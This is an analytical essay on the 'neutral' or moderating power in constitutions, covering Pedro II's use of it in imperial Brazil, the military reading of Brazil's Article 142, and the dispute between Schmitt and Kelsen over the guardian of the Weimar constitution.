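Pedro I abdicated in 1831, leaving the throne to his five-year-old son. The liberals who took over forbade the regents to dissolve the Chamber, and a majority of deputies wanted to abolish the moderating power. Senators who had served Pedro I resisted. The compromise of 1834 kept the moderating power but abolished the Council of State, which had advised on its use. Provinces from Pará to Rio Grande do Sul rose in revolt during the regency. Conservatives concluded that the country needed a real emperor, although a child on the throne and a weak central government would have caused trouble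 under most constitutions.

### Pedro II and the two parties

In 1840 parliament declared Pedro II of age at fourteen, and he reigned until 1889. He dissolved the Chamber eleven times, in 1842, 1844, 1849, 1863, 1868, 1872, 1878, 1881, 1884, 1885 and 1889. Conservatives and Liberals, or coalitions close to them, replaced one another in government about eight times. The party in office won every election that followed a dissolution.

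The governing party won elections because its ministers controlled the provincial presidents and the police, and elections were rarely free. According to Lynch, a party out of office could therefore return only by force or with the emperor's help. When the governing party had split too badly to rule, Pedro consulted the political leaders at length, chose a prime minister from the opposition and granted him a dissolution, so that he could secure his own majority in a new election. Pedro explained to an Austrian diplomat that if the parties did not take turns, the excluded one might get angry and "commit disagreeable acts".

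In his diary he wrote that he belonged to neither party, so that both would support the country's institutions. He compared the system to a well-built machine that he left alone until the wheels creaked, then added a little grease. This sounds like Constant's neutral monarch, but he also refused to be a "mere occupier of a place". Ministers had to bring every important decision to a meeting with him, where he gave his opinion but, by his own account, did not impose it. He also vetoed names for the cabinet. He reasoned that since no independent public opinion existed, he couldn't assume that a cabinet spoke for the country.

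Lynch reports a count of the 37 cabinets that left office during the reign. The Chamber brought down 19, the crown 10 and both together 3, while the other 5 fell by the prime minister's own decision or for other reasons. These figures are evidence against the charge that Pedro was an absolute ruler with a parliament for show. Even deputies who owed their seats to a cabinet often turned against it when their party split. The figures are weaker evidence about who chose the party in power, because the Chamber that overthrew a Liberal prime minister was usually Liberal too.

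Pedro's best moment as an arbiter came early. Liberals had taken up arms in São Paulo and Minas Gerais in 1842 and lost. Lynch writes that the Conservative cabinet refused to pardon them in 1844, so the emperor replaced it with one that sympathized with them and then granted an amnesty. Further amnesties followed in Rio Grande do Sul in 1845 and in Pernambuco in 1851. The regents had granted half a dozen amnesties with little effect, but these brought the rebels back into politics. Joaquim Nabuco gives a less flattering account of the 1844 change in *Um Estadista do Império*, his biography of his father, a Liberal senator. He writes that the cabinet fell because the emperor refused to let it dismiss an official, although such dismissals were the executive's decision. Both accounts may be true, since a quarrel over one post could have exposed a wider disagreement.

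### The crisis of 1868

In July 1868 Brazil was in the fourth year of a war with Paraguay. Zacarias de Góis e Vasconcelos led a cabinet that had a Liberal majority in the Chamber. The army's commander, the Marquess of Caxias, was a Conservative, and in 1866 the cabinet had dropped its war minister to get him to serve. The debates in the *Anais do Senado* show how weak the cabinet looked. When a senator complained on 1 July that ministries now seemed to depend on the will of the crown alone, another added, "And that of the general in chief."

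The break came when the emperor used his moderating power to fill a vacant Senate seat for Rio Grande do Norte with a man the ministers would not accept. They voted unanimously to resign. He asked them to reconsider, thought it over himself for a few days, and accepted their resignations on 14 July. Zacarias asked to be excused from naming a successor, and the emperor sent for the Viscount of Itaboraí, a Conservative whose party held only a small minority of the Chamber.

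On 17 July Senator José Thomaz Nabuco de Araújo protested. He granted that the new ministry was legal, since the emperor could appoint whom he liked, but he denied that it was legitimate. He compared it to slavery, which was also legal in Brazil. Respecting the nation's will would have meant choosing another cabinet from the existing majority. He summed up the system in a sorites, a chain of statements that each begin where the last one ended. The moderating power calls whomever it wants to form a ministry, "the ministry makes the election; the election makes the majority". If all three statements are true, the emperor chooses the majority as well as the ministers, and no Chamber can ever show that he chose wrongly.

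The Baron of São Lourenço immediately replied that if votes weren't free, the Liberal majority was "official" too, and a cabinet did nothing improper by leaving once it had lost the emperor's confidence. Nabuco had in fact admitted that this majority was only as legitimate as all the others, so his chain of reasoning cannot prove that the Liberals should have stayed in office. It is a stronger objection to dissolution itself, because Constant's appeal to the people required free elections. When the cabinet controls the election, an emperor who dismisses one cabinet and dissolves the chamber for its successor has decided the result.

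Pedro wrote in the margin of an 1886 pamphlet by Joaquim Nabuco that he had refused to give way over the senator because he wanted to end the war with the greatest honour and advantage for Brazil. The Liberal ministry could not continue while Caxias led the army. So by his own account he used the moderating power to get the war policy he wanted, and as head of the executive he was a party to the conflict. The elder Nabuco had made the same point to him on 18 July, at the Council of State meeting on dissolving the Chamber. The moderating power is a judge, he said, and to be a judge it must not be a party. Pedro dissolved the Chamber anyway. The Conservatives won the election and governed for ten years.

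### Zacarias against Uruguay

Zacarias had foreseen the legal problem. In an 1860 book on the moderating power, he argued that ministers had to answer for all the emperor's acts, whatever heading the constitution put them under, because an inviolable monarch whose acts nobody answered for was absolute. His resignation in 1868 was consistent with this, since he refused to answer for a choice he had not made. But resigning left the emperor free to do as he chose. In 1869 Itaboraí defended the system by saying that ministers who could not agree with the crown could always resign.

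The Viscount of Uruguay, a Conservative who had helped to build the centralized state, replied to the Liberal argument in 1862. If the moderating power depended on ministers, he wrote, it would depend on the parliamentary majorities that kept them in office, and ministers would have to rig elections to get those majorities. The victims of an oppressive ruling party would have no one above the parties to turn to. He argued that an emperor could protect them because he was permanent and had less interest in the struggle.

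Uruguay understood the danger better than Zacarias did. Giving the emperor's powers to the cabinet before elections were honest would probably have kept one party in office for good. But ministers were already rigging elections, and the emperor's remedy relied on ministers rigging them again for the other party. An angry party could wait for its turn instead of rebelling, but it looked to the palace for that turn rather than to the voters. Uruguay also assumed the emperor was detached, which is hard to accept given the events of 1868.

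The constitution of 1824 lasted 65 years, longer than any other Brazil has had, and after the defeat of a Liberal revolt in Pernambuco in 1848 and 1849 neither party took up arms again. Many of the Spanish American republics went through repeated coups and civil wars in the same decades. This is evidence for the moderating power, though not conclusive, since Chile, as Lynch notes, was also stable and was a republic. The Brazilian peace did not extend to the slaves, and the emperor was not neutral when he acted on their behalf. *Um Estadista do Império* calls him the decisive force, with the nation's assent, behind the law of 1871 that freed the children of slave mothers. Most readers today will think he was right to take a side, but in doing so he was governing rather than acting as a neutral power.

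The crown also lost support with each change of party. Joaquim Nabuco dated the final phase of the empire from his father's speech, which reunited the Liberals against what they called personal power. A group of them left in 1870 to found the Republican party. In 1888 abolition without compensation turned many planters against the throne, and army officers also had grievances. The emperor used his power for the last time in June 1889, when he called the Liberals to office and dissolved the Chamber. They won overwhelmingly. On 15 November, five days before the new Chamber was due to open, Marshal Deodoro da Fonseca overthrew the monarchy, and hardly anyone fought for it. The moderating power alone doesn't explain this, but because of it the public held the emperor responsible whenever a party was excluded from office, and the constitution gave people no lawful way to replace him.

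Pedro I of Brazil, who was briefly also King Pedro IV of Portugal, granted Portugal a charter in 1826 with a moderating power modelled on the Brazilian one. Continentino and Figueiredo count these two constitutions as the only ones to have adopted it. With interruptions, the Portuguese charter survived until the republic of 1910. As in Brazil, the king usually changed the government first and let an election confirm it. In May 1907 King Carlos dissolved the chamber without calling elections and let his prime minister, João Franco, rule by decree, which is the danger that Comte had pointed out to Constant in 1815. Assassins killed the king in February 1908.

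### The armed forces as moderating power

The Brazilian republic abolished the office, but according to Lynch, liberal lawyers such as Rui Barbosa wanted the Supreme Court to take over its role, while officers claimed it for the army. Deodoro asked Barbosa why the draft constitution gave him no right to dissolve parliament. He dissolved it without that right in November 1891 and had to resign within three weeks.

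The present dispute concerns Article 142 of Brazil's 1988 constitution. The article places the armed forces "under the supreme authority of the President of the Republic" and makes them responsible for defending the country, guaranteeing the constitutional powers and, at the request of any of these powers, guaranteeing law and order (Congresso em Foco, 2024). Continentino and Figueiredo trace the wording to lobbying by the army, whose staff supplied part of the draft in 1987. Supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, read the article as permission for the military to settle conflicts between the branches of government, and called for action against the Supreme Court. Continentino and Figueiredo trace this reading partly to Schmitt's claim that the president, not the judges, guards the constitution.

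The article's own terms contradict the reading. If the armed forces obey the president, they can't be neutral in a dispute between the president and the court. Soldiers can also imprison people, which Constant's arbiter could never do.

After Bolsonaro lost the election of October 2022, his supporters demanded that the army annul it, and on 8 January 2023 a crowd stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Investigators then found a draft decree that would have declared a state of defence, an emergency regime, to "correct" the electoral process.

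The Supreme Court ruled on the article in a case brought by the Democratic Labour Party. On 8 April 2024 it decided unanimously that the armed forces have no constitutional power to intervene in disputes between the branches, as Voice of America's *Brazil Supreme Court strikes down military intervention thesis* (2024) reports. AFP quotes the lead judge, Luiz Fux, on the urgency of stopping "dangerous interpretations that distort the constitution". In an opinion published by the court, Justice Flávio Dino called the theory of a military moderating power delirious. The judges had an obvious interest in the answer, because the protesters wanted soldiers to act against their court. But both of Bolsonaro's appointees voted with the rest, as Sá Pessoa notes in an Associated Press report that calls the decision "largely symbolic".

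The criminal cases had more force. In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. It also convicted three generals, two of them former defence ministers, and a former commander of the navy. The 2024 ruling did not change the wording of Article 142. Early in 2026 Continentino and Figueiredo wrote that the movement behind the military reading was still alive and had substantial public support. They want Brazil to revise the constitutional provisions on civilian control, and they warn that earlier coups there went ahead without a sound legal argument.

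## How did Schmitt turn a king's role into an elected president's?

Carl Schmitt worked out what the Reich president could do in an emergency before he described the president as a neutral power. He had a low opinion of Constant, who coined the phrase. In a 1919 book on political romanticism, he presented Constant as a romantic who used politics as material for literature, citing Constant's comparison of Napoleon with Attila and Genghis Khan. *La cuestión del poder neutral en Schmitt* (Dotti, 2008) points out that Schmitt kept this opinion while he borrowed from Constant. In the late 1920s he still listed Constant among the "literary heralds" of liberal parliamentarism. By 1931, the president Schmitt described held powers that Constant would have refused to any king.

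### Suspending an article and breaching it

In the spring of 1924 Schmitt gave a paper on Article 48 to a meeting of German professors of public law in Jena. The difficulty was the article's list of seven basic rights that the president could suspend in an emergency. The natural reading is that the list sets a limit, so the president has to respect all the constitution's other provisions.

Vinx explains in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship* that Schmitt got around the list by arguing that it limited which articles the president could suspend, but not which he could breach. When the president suspends an article, it loses its legal force for a time and every official may ignore it. When he breaches an article, it stays in force for everyone, and he makes an exception to it in a particular case. Free expression was on the list, so the president could suspend it, and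 any police officer could then seize any newspaper. The constitution's ban on exceptional courts was not on the list, so he could not suspend it and leave every local commander free to set up courts. On Schmitt's reading, however, he could order one such court himself to deal with one revolt.

Schmitt's reading matched how Article 48 was used in practice. On 13 January 1920 President Ebert declared a state of emergency in most of Germany and gave the defence minister, Gustav Noske, executive power there. The strict reading would have made that order unlawful, because none of the seven articles the president could suspend concerns who runs the administration. According to Vidal Cernadas (2024), in *Los poderes dictatoriales del Presidente de la República de Weimar*, governments came to treat the list of articles as only a set of examples. But Schmitt's reading left almost no limit on the president's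 methods. He cited a member of the constituent assembly who had said that Article 48 would even permit poison gas against unrest.

Schmitt still limited the president's aims. In a 1921 book he had distinguished two kinds of dictator. A commissarial dictator acts on someone else's commission and sets aside parts of a constitution in order to save it. A sovereign dictator sets aside the whole constitution in order to make a new one. The president could only be a commissarial dictator, because only the people could make a constitution. Schmitt insisted that a state has either a sovereign dictatorship or a constitution, but not both. The president of 1924 is therefore an agent whom the people send against an enemy, whereas Constant's king is supposed to have no enemy among the powers he balances.

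Dotti thinks Schmitt already had Constant in mind two years earlier, in *Political Theology* (1922). There Schmitt contrasted the president's powers with Article 14 of the French Charter, which Charles X used in July 1830, and he dated the Charter to 1815 instead of 1814. Constant's own constitution dates from 1815, so Dotti takes the error as a sign that Schmitt had merged the two texts. A wrong date is weak evidence, though, and Schmitt first clearly used Constant's idea in 1925.

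### Ebert and Bavaria

Ebert died in office on 28 February 1925. On 15 March, two weeks before the first round of the election to replace him, Schmitt published an article about the presidency in a Catholic daily, the *Kölnische Volkszeitung*. He wrote that nobody had properly examined a concept from nineteenth-century theory, Constant's *pouvoir neutre*. He defined its holder as an independent mediator who balances the differences between the legislative and governing powers, without taking over the leadership himself, so that the complicated machine of the state can run without friction.

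Schmitt's example came from the summer of 1922. After right-wing assassins murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, Ebert issued an emergency decree that restricted political meetings and created a special court to try enemies of the republic. In July the Reichstag passed a law with similar rules. Bavaria's conservative government refused to apply it and issued its own rules. Article 48 allowed Ebert to use the army to make Bavaria obey, but he negotiated, and the two governments reached a compromise in August. Schmitt praised him for defusing the conflict instead of deciding it by command, and advised voters to choose someone with the same prudence and discretion.

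Ebert had certainly shown restraint, but it is harder to call him neutral. The quarrel was between Bavaria and the Reich, he was the head of the Reich, and he had created the kind of court the Bavarians objected to. He also used none of the tools Constant had given the king, such as dismissing ministers or dissolving a chamber. He relied on persuasion, and the Bavarians knew that he could send troops if it failed. Schmitt openly connected this persuasion to the emergency power, describing Ebert's caution as a way of practising Article 48. Schmitt's article first linked the emergency power with the neutral power, and at this stage he admired the president for leaving the emergency power unused.

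### Leader or mediator?

Schmitt's *Constitutional Theory* (1928) discusses the president of a republic in the chapter on monarchy. Schmitt called this president the monarch of a parliamentary monarchy in republican form. The constitution keeps such a figure, he argued, because parliament needs a counterweight. He took the idea of a neutral power from Constant and described its holder as an "invisible *modérateur*" who softens the friction between the other powers. He also cited the reign of Louis-Philippe, the Belgian constitution of 1831 and the Brazilian one of 1824. Louis-Philippe is an odd choice to illustrate neutrality, given his long support for Guizot.

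In the same book Schmitt based his reading of Article 48 on a distinction between the constitution, which is the people's basic decision about the kind of state they want, and constitutional laws, which are the separate articles of the written text. In his view, only the people may touch the constitution, but the articles exist to serve it, so the president may suspend or breach them to save the constitution as a whole. Schmitt argued that treating every article as untouchable would put a particular law above the state's existence. Vinx points out that this gives guardianship two meanings. A guardian can protect the rights that the text guarantees, or can protect a political order, if necessary by disregarding those rights. Schmitt used the first meaning when he warned against parliamentary majorities, and the second when he described what the president could do.

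Schmitt described the president in two ways that do not fit together well. According to Dotti, Schmitt wrote in one passage that the president is "the man of confidence of the people", that his election is a great acclamation by the German people, and that the office's purpose is a form of political leadership. This at least explains why millions of people should vote for him. But the Weimar constitution also had a chancellor, who set the guidelines of policy and depended on the Reichstag. If the president led as well, the country would have two leaders, both with a claim to speak for the people. Schmitt saw that they would often disagree and that voters would have to settle one dispute after another.

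Schmitt answered that the president is the "objective man", independent of the parties, and not a leader in this sense. He is an arbiter who doesn't decide anything but brings the parties to agree because they respect and trust him. This work is by nature discreet, almost invisible, and it is possible only if the president frees himself from the demands of every party.

Schmitt's argument depends mostly on that last condition, but he did not explain how a president would come to meet it. Constant at least had reasons to expect calm from a king, and in 1815 he had denied that an elected head of state could play this part. An election campaign rewards the candidate who rouses the most people, and the winner has no special reason to become invisible on taking office.

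Schmitt's two descriptions are closest to each other when the powers are deadlocked. The president can then dissolve the Reichstag or put a law to a popular vote, and the voters settle the matter. In 1928 Schmitt called the people "the high, deciding third" between parliament and government. This is close to Constant's view of dissolution as an appeal to the people, and it leaves the president little to do except put the question to the voters.

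### A speech to the industrialists

The appeal to the voters looked much less promising after September 1930, when an early election gave the Nazis 107 of the 577 seats. On 4 November Schmitt spoke at a meeting of an association of industrialists from the Rhineland and Westphalia, nicknamed the *Langnamverein* ("long-name association"). He took part in the discussion after a textile manufacturer, a banker and a steelmaker had lectured on the economic crisis. The manufacturer had said that nothing would improve without a new constitution. *Pluralismo, constitución, neutralidad* (Fraile, 2026) reconstructs the argument of Schmitt's remarks, which fill fewer than seven pages of the minutes.

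Schmitt told the industrialists that quarrels between the Reich and the states were stage scenery, and that the real powers behind it were parties, interest groups and religious bodies, which kept a firm hold on much of the electorate in every part of the country. He counted these organised groups as the first of three political forces in Germany. The second was what remained of a civil service independent of the parties, together with the armed forces, with the Reich president at its centre. The third was public opinion, which he thought could be decisive but was hard to predict.

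He then advised against a new constitution. The groups that profited from the existing arrangement were strong enough to block the two-thirds majority that any amendment required. Making the nation choose between capitalism and socialism, as the manufacturer wished, would lead to a catastrophe, he said. Two years earlier Schmitt had criticised the constitution for leaving that choice open. Now he said that leaving it open might be one reason Germany had kept some order for ten years. He recommended instead that a lawful government use every means the constitution offered, which he said would let it carry out essential reforms at once. He argued that a government that depended on changing majorities could never manage anything like a five-year plan.

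Schmitt was more cautious than his audience, and Fraile counts the speech among his clearest statements of support for the republic's institutions. But his use of the word "neutral" had changed. In 1925 it described a power standing between two sides. In the 1930 speech, the parties and parliament form one camp, and the neutral forces under the president form another. In an essay that year on neutrality in domestic politics, Schmitt wrote that "neutral" here means only the opposite of the unstable coalition state and its methods, and that such neutrality needs unusual strength because it has to resist powerful groups. A president who leads the forces opposed to the parties can hardly mediate between a government and the parliament in which those parties sit.

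### The argument of 1931

Schmitt first argued that the president was the guardian of the constitution in an article of March 1929. That June he gave a lecture in Berlin titled "The Lack of a *Pouvoir Neutre* in the New Germany", although his article had already identified such a power. The book followed in 1931 (Portuguese translation *O Guardião da Constituição*, 2007). In its introduction he wrote that a call for a guardian usually shows that a constitution is in trouble, and he traced such calls back to England after Cromwell's death in 1658. He also mentioned the Senate that France created in 1799 to preserve its constitution. On 3 April 1814 the Senate deposed Napoleon for violating the constitution, but only after his military defeat. Constant published his own proposal seven weeks later.

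The argument of the book has four steps.

1. Organised interests have captured parliament. In the nineteenth century the people's representatives faced a royal government and defended the constitution against it. After the monarchy fell, society no longer faced a separate state and in effect took the state over. Parliament became the place where parties with their own staff and loyal voters trade favours for their followers, and no majority lasts. As Górnisiewicz (2021), in *Dispute over the Guardian of the Constitution*, relates, Schmitt added that the coalition in office calls its own use of power legal and any serious attack on it a coup. Its opponents answer that it has closed their lawful way to power, and each side sincerely believes its own account. Parliament can't protect the constitution because its members are fighting over it.

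2. A court can't do the job either. A judge applies a rule that already exists to the facts of a case. If a statute plainly contradicts a clear article of the constitution, any court may refuse to apply the statute, and nobody needs a special guardian. Usually, though, the article is vague, or two articles conflict, because the constitution was a compromise to begin with. Whoever then fixes the meaning adds to the constitution, and Schmitt calls this legislation, whatever robes the person wears. The parties would fight to put their own people on such a court, and politics would take over justice. The court would also come too late, since it judges after the event, and rule by judges whom nobody can easily dismiss would be an "aristocracy of the robe".

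3. Some independent body has to hold the state together. Without one, the constitution becomes a contract between power blocs, and any of them may walk away from it. The Marxist philosopher Karl Korsch, in a 1932 review, *Carl Schmitt, The Guardian of the Constitution*, summed up the choice that Schmitt offered. The state could accept that it was only a "contract of social power-complexes", or it could try to reach the necessary decision through the strength of the whole.

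4. The Reich president is that body. The whole people elects him, so he does not owe his office to a parliamentary coalition. He serves for seven years, longer than any Reichstag, and removing him is difficult. He swears to uphold the constitution. He can dissolve the Reichstag and call a popular vote on a law, which lets him turn to the people over the heads of the parties. Civil servants and army officers, who are supposed to serve the whole community, receive their appointments from him.

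The second step is the most persuasive, since disputes about a constitution do usually concern its vague parts, but it also causes Schmitt the most trouble. He admits that even an ordinary judgment contains some decision that the rule doesn't supply, so the difference between a court that applies the law and one that makes it is a matter of degree. Vinx observes that a president who settles what a disputed article means makes constitutional law just as much as a court would. Schmitt could answer that the president, unlike the judges, has the people's vote behind him. That answer depends on the fourth step, which conflicts with his own speech of 1930. If organised groups keep a firm hold on much of the electorate, they also have that hold when it elects a president. Kelsen attacked the fourth step too.

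In the book Schmitt distinguished two kinds of arbiter for quarrels between the holders of political power. A stronger third party above them may decide the matter, but he is then the sovereign and no longer a guardian. A neutral third party may instead stand beside them and help them settle it, which is what the president is supposed to do. Schmitt spent a chapter on a modern example, the state's arbitrator in wage disputes, who tried to bring employers and unions to an agreement. If they refused his proposal, the state could declare it binding on both. The example fits Schmitt's president, but it also shows how easily someone who stands beside the parties can end up above them.

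### Eight kinds of neutrality

In the book, Schmitt also lists eight meanings that people give to the word "neutral" when they apply it to the state. Four lead away from a political decision and four lead towards one. A dispute over whether churches should run public schools shows how they differ.

If neutrality means staying out, the state tolerates every kind of school and supports none. If the state is neutral as a machine is, officials pay and inspect schools by fixed rules, whoever is in office. Neutrality can also mean an equal chance, so that every party may try to win a majority, which then decides about the schools. Or it can mean equal shares, with money and buildings for every group. In all four cases the state itself has no view on the question.

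The other four kinds belong to people who do settle disputes. A judge is neutral because he follows a rule that both sides recognise. An expert is neutral if he knows the subject and has no interest in the result. Someone who represents a whole that includes both sides can be neutral by deciding for the sake of that whole. An outsider can be neutral because he belongs to neither side, and he can impose a settlement. Schmitt's example is British rule over Hindus and Muslims in India.

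For Schmitt, the president's neutrality has to come from his connection to the whole political unity. He is not a judge, and Schmitt did not believe that experts could take the politics out of government, because he thought everything of public interest was political in some way. In the 1929 article he had written that an office that relates to the whole political unity always stands in opposition to economic and social groups, and must therefore be superior to them, or at least neutral towards them.

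Constant's king is closer to being an outsider, since no party chose him. An elected president can't be an outsider in his own country, and Schmitt instead gave him a kind of neutrality that requires much less than people normally expect of an arbiter. The president may have a stake, which is the unity of the state, and he doesn't have to treat the parties alike. He can use his full power against one of them and remain neutral, provided that he does it for the whole, and he himself judges what the whole requires.

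### Acting only in case of need

In the 1931 book Schmitt still described the president's ordinary work as restrained. The Bavarian jurist Max von Seydel had asked what was left of reigning if one took away governing. Schmitt answered with a Roman distinction between *auctoritas*, the standing that makes others listen, and *potestas*, the power to command. He wrote that a neutral head of state represents the permanence of the state, mediates, preserves and regulates, and takes action only in case of need. This seems to remove the tension in the 1928 text, because the president can be a discreet mediator in normal times and a commander in a crisis.

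But the solution depends on crises being rare, and in 1931 they weren't. Vidal Cernadas reports that the Reichstag passed 34 laws that year while the president issued 44 emergency decrees. Schmitt supported this use of Article 48. In another 1931 text he defended a decree of 1 December 1930 that cut civil servants' pay, among other savings. Article 129 of the constitution protected their established rights, and it was not among the seven articles that the president could suspend. The 1924 distinction did not help his defence much either, because a pay cut for every civil servant is a general rule and hardly an exception in a single case.

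Schmitt argued that Article 129 protected the civil service as an institution, not the salary of each official. He also accepted that the president's decrees could have the force of law, even though in 1924 he had warned against confusing measures that break through the constitution with laws that change it. He gave his reason openly. He argued that the difficulties with Article 48 came from a Reichstag whose parties had left it unable to act, and that narrowing the president's powers would not cure that.

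Dotti finds an early sign of the same change in a footnote to the 1931 book, where Schmitt called a Spanish draft constitution of July 1929 an interesting attempt to join the king's moderating function to a council of state that stood above the parties. The draft came from the government of General Miguel Primo de Rivera, dictator since 1923. Dotti takes the footnote as a first hint that Schmitt's neutral power was turning into a dictator who protects the constitution. One footnote can't prove that, but Schmitt's defence of the pay decree also suggests it. The emergency power that Ebert had kept in reserve in 1922 had become an ordinary way to make law, and the people, whom Schmitt had called the deciding third in 1928, now mattered mainly as the source of the president's authority.

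Constant had also dealt with emergencies, and he gave the neutral power no special part in them. Article 66 of the constitution he wrote for Napoleon in April 1815 allowed a state of siege in only two cases, foreign invasion and civil disorder. The government could declare one during an invasion, but a declaration over civil disorder required a law, which both chambers had to pass. If the chambers were not in session, the government could act alone, but it had to turn its declaration into a bill within the first fifteen days of their next meeting.

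Dotti sees a likeness between this article and Article 48. The comparison holds for periods when the French chambers were not sitting. When they were, Napoleon's government needed a majority before it could declare a state of siege against rebels, whereas the Reich president could act first, and his opponents then needed a majority to stop him.

The table compares Constant's king with the president as Schmitt interpreted the office by 1931.

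| | Constant's king | Schmitt's president |
|---|---|---|
| Source of office | Birth, for life | Direct vote of the whole people for seven years, with re-election possible |
| Link to the executive | Appoints and dismisses the ministers, who govern and answer for what they do | Appoints and dismisses the chancellor, but needs the signature of the chancellor or a minister on every order he issues. When the Reichstag has no majority, the chancellor can govern through the president's decrees |
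| Permitted acts | Dismiss ministers, dissolve the elected chamber, veto laws, create peers, pardon, decide on war and peace | Mediate, dissolve the Reichstag, put laws to a popular vote, pardon, appoint civil servants and officers |
| Emergency powers | None of his own. Under Article 66 of 1815, a state of siege in civil disorder needed a law, or a bill soon afterwards if the chambers were away | Any measure he thinks necessary, including breaches of articles he may not suspend and decrees with the force of law, unless the Reichstag demands their repeal |
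| Means of removal | None, since his person is inviolable | A popular vote, which two thirds of the Reichstag must request. If the voters keep him, he starts a new term and the Reichstag is dissolved |

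## What did Kelsen object, and can Schmitt be defended?

Kelsen was teaching in Cologne when Schmitt's book appeared in early 1931, and he replied to it later that year. In his very early work, Schmitt had been close to Kelsen on some basic questions, such as the separation of what is from what ought to be (Paulson 2014), but little of that agreement remained by 1931.

Kelsen's essay, collected in Portuguese in *Jurisdição constitucional* (Kelsen, 2003), begins with the purpose of a constitution, which is to set legal limits on the use of power. Guarding the constitution means making sure that nobody oversteps those limits. Kelsen writes that those who hold the power are the least suited to this job, because they have both the opportunity and the political motive to break the rules. Lawyers agree on no principle more firmly than that nobody may be judge in his own cause. Most of Kelsen's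 objections to Schmitt's president rest on this principle.

### A theory made for kings

Kelsen calls the neutral power a dusty stage prop that Schmitt had fetched from the theatre of constitutional monarchy. He had explained the purpose it served there in a 1929 paper, *Kelsen on the nature and development of constitutional adjudication*. Under an absolute king, whatever the king wanted was law, so it hardly mattered whether a law was constitutional. It mattered a great deal once statutes needed parliament's consent. But instead of asking who should check, as one would expect, lawyers taught that the command in a statute came from the king alone and that parliament only helped to settle its content. The king's signature was supposed to confirm that the statute had come about properly. A statute that appeared in the official gazette with his signature therefore counted as valid, whether or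 not parliament had played its constitutional part. This left control to the king, in Kelsen's words "the one power that is itself most in need of being controlled".

In 1931 Kelsen added that the same lawyers contradicted themselves. They described the king as a third party above the quarrels of parliament and government, but also said he held all the power of the state, including the power to legislate. Kelsen thought it pointless to complain about the contradiction, because he took the theory to be political ideology that compensated the king for power he had lost and helped to block calls for a constitutional court.

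This is only partly fair to Constant, who wanted to take the power to govern away from the king, whereas the lawyers Kelsen describes wanted to leave it with him. But the Brazilian emperor's advisers had used Constant's theory to strengthen a crown that also governed, so Kelsen was right that the theory could serve a monarch's interests.

Schmitt can answer that the history of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Republicans had created the Reich presidency deliberately, and nobody needed to console a president for lost powers. Górnisiewicz reports that Hugo Preuss, one of the constitution's main drafters, thought the constitution should respond to the widespread distrust of parliaments in Germany, and that this is why the people elected the president directly.

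Kelsen's objection to Schmitt's use of history is harder to answer. Articles 85 and 87 of the Weimar constitution required a law for the budget and for government borrowing. Schmitt argued that this requirement was left over from the old contest between kings and parliaments, so a presidential decree under Article 48 could take the place of a law. He thus dismissed a nineteenth-century idea that protected parliament as out of date while reviving another that helped the president. The most he could say in his defence is that he was reviving the king's function and not the king, because election by the whole people now did what birth had once done, but this defence depends entirely on the election.

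Kelsen's suspicion extends beyond kings and presidents. In a footnote he applies it to the nineteenth-century jurist Bluntschli, who thought that parliament's make-up guaranteed that it would respect the constitution. Kelsen also traces the idea of the judge as a machine that merely finds decisions already in the statute to constitutional monarchy. Judges who had just become independent of the king were not supposed to notice how much power the law gave them. A court that denies having any power of its own is therefore open to the same objection.

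### Who elects the president?

Schmitt argued that election by the whole German people made the president independent. Kelsen replied that only a majority, or sometimes just the largest minority, elects the president, and that the parties press their candidates on the voters as hard as they can. Górnisiewicz cites Kelsen's question about what guarantees that the winner won't be a "party-comrade". Kelsen found neutrality far more plausible in a hereditary monarch.

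Schmitt's case requires only that the president be freer of party ties than the other possible guardians of the constitution. A chancellor could lose office in any week, while the president served for seven years. Because Germany had so many parties, he also needed votes from several of them, and none could then claim him for itself. This defence is decent for the middle of a first term but weaker near the end, because the constitution allowed re-election and a president who wanted to stay needed the parties again. A judge who serves until retirement never has to campaign, and Kelsen added that a constitutional court is at least as independent as the president.

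Kelsen showed only that an election does not guarantee neutrality, and a politician may still be neutral after winning one. But Schmitt had claimed that the election itself made the president neutral. That claim fails for any elected president, even one with few powers, and Constant had rejected it in 1815 for much the same reasons.

### Neutral power and Article 48

Kelsen thought the line between neutral and active power was a fiction even in Constant's case. He took Constant to mean that the king is neutral because his power is merely passive, yet constitutions let such kings sign treaties, approve laws, command the army and the fleet, and appoint officials and judges. "Passive" is a harsh summary, since Constant expected his king to remove people from power. But Constant also gave the king power over war and peace, which has nothing to do with removing anyone, so the criticism identifies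 a weakness in his account.

Kelsen worried more about such an office also having the powers of Article 48. Schmitt insisted that the president stood beside the other powers, not above them, but he interpreted Article 48 so broadly that, in Kelsen's view, the president inevitably became the sovereign lord of the state. Kelsen wrote that Schmitt's refusal to call this power a dictatorship did not make it any smaller.

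A defender of Schmitt would point out that a guardian who can only give advice will not stop an armed uprising. But Constant left emergencies to the government and the chambers, and he called neither of them neutral. The Reichstag's power to make the president revoke an emergency measure does not help Schmitt much either, since the president could dissolve the Reichstag.

This objection succeeds only against a president who has emergency powers or governs in some other way. A president who can dissolve parliament and appoint a prime minister, but can't issue decrees, is no more active than Constant's king. The objection largely doesn't apply to courts either, because they command no troops and don't make policy by decree.

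### Judge in his own cause

Every order the president issued needed the signature of the chancellor or a minister. Schmitt could count this as a check on the president, but Kelsen used it against Schmitt. If the president can act only with the government, then making him the guardian of the constitution gives the job to him and the government together. Kelsen thought writers on monarchy had used the same trick when they spoke only of the king, although the king could do nothing without his ministers.

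The government was also likely to violate the constitution. Schmitt conceded that in the nineteenth century the king's executive had been the danger to constitutions, but he held that in his own time people feared the legislature above all. Kelsen found this extraordinary. He wrote that whether the president and his ministers were acting lawfully under Article 48 was a question of life and death for the Weimar constitution. Austria's experience supported him, since its constitutional court had come into conflict with the government, not with parliament.

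Schmitt's best reply is that somebody must always be judge in his own cause. A court with the last word decides how far its own powers go, as Brazil's Supreme Court did in 2024 when it rejected the theory that soldiers could overrule it. If this disqualifies a guardian, no constitution can have one. Kelsen has no complete answer to that, but the problem comes up much less often for a court, which faces it when a case concerns its own powers. The Reich president faced it almost every time he signed an emergency decree, because the same people issued the decree and judged that the constitution permitted it.

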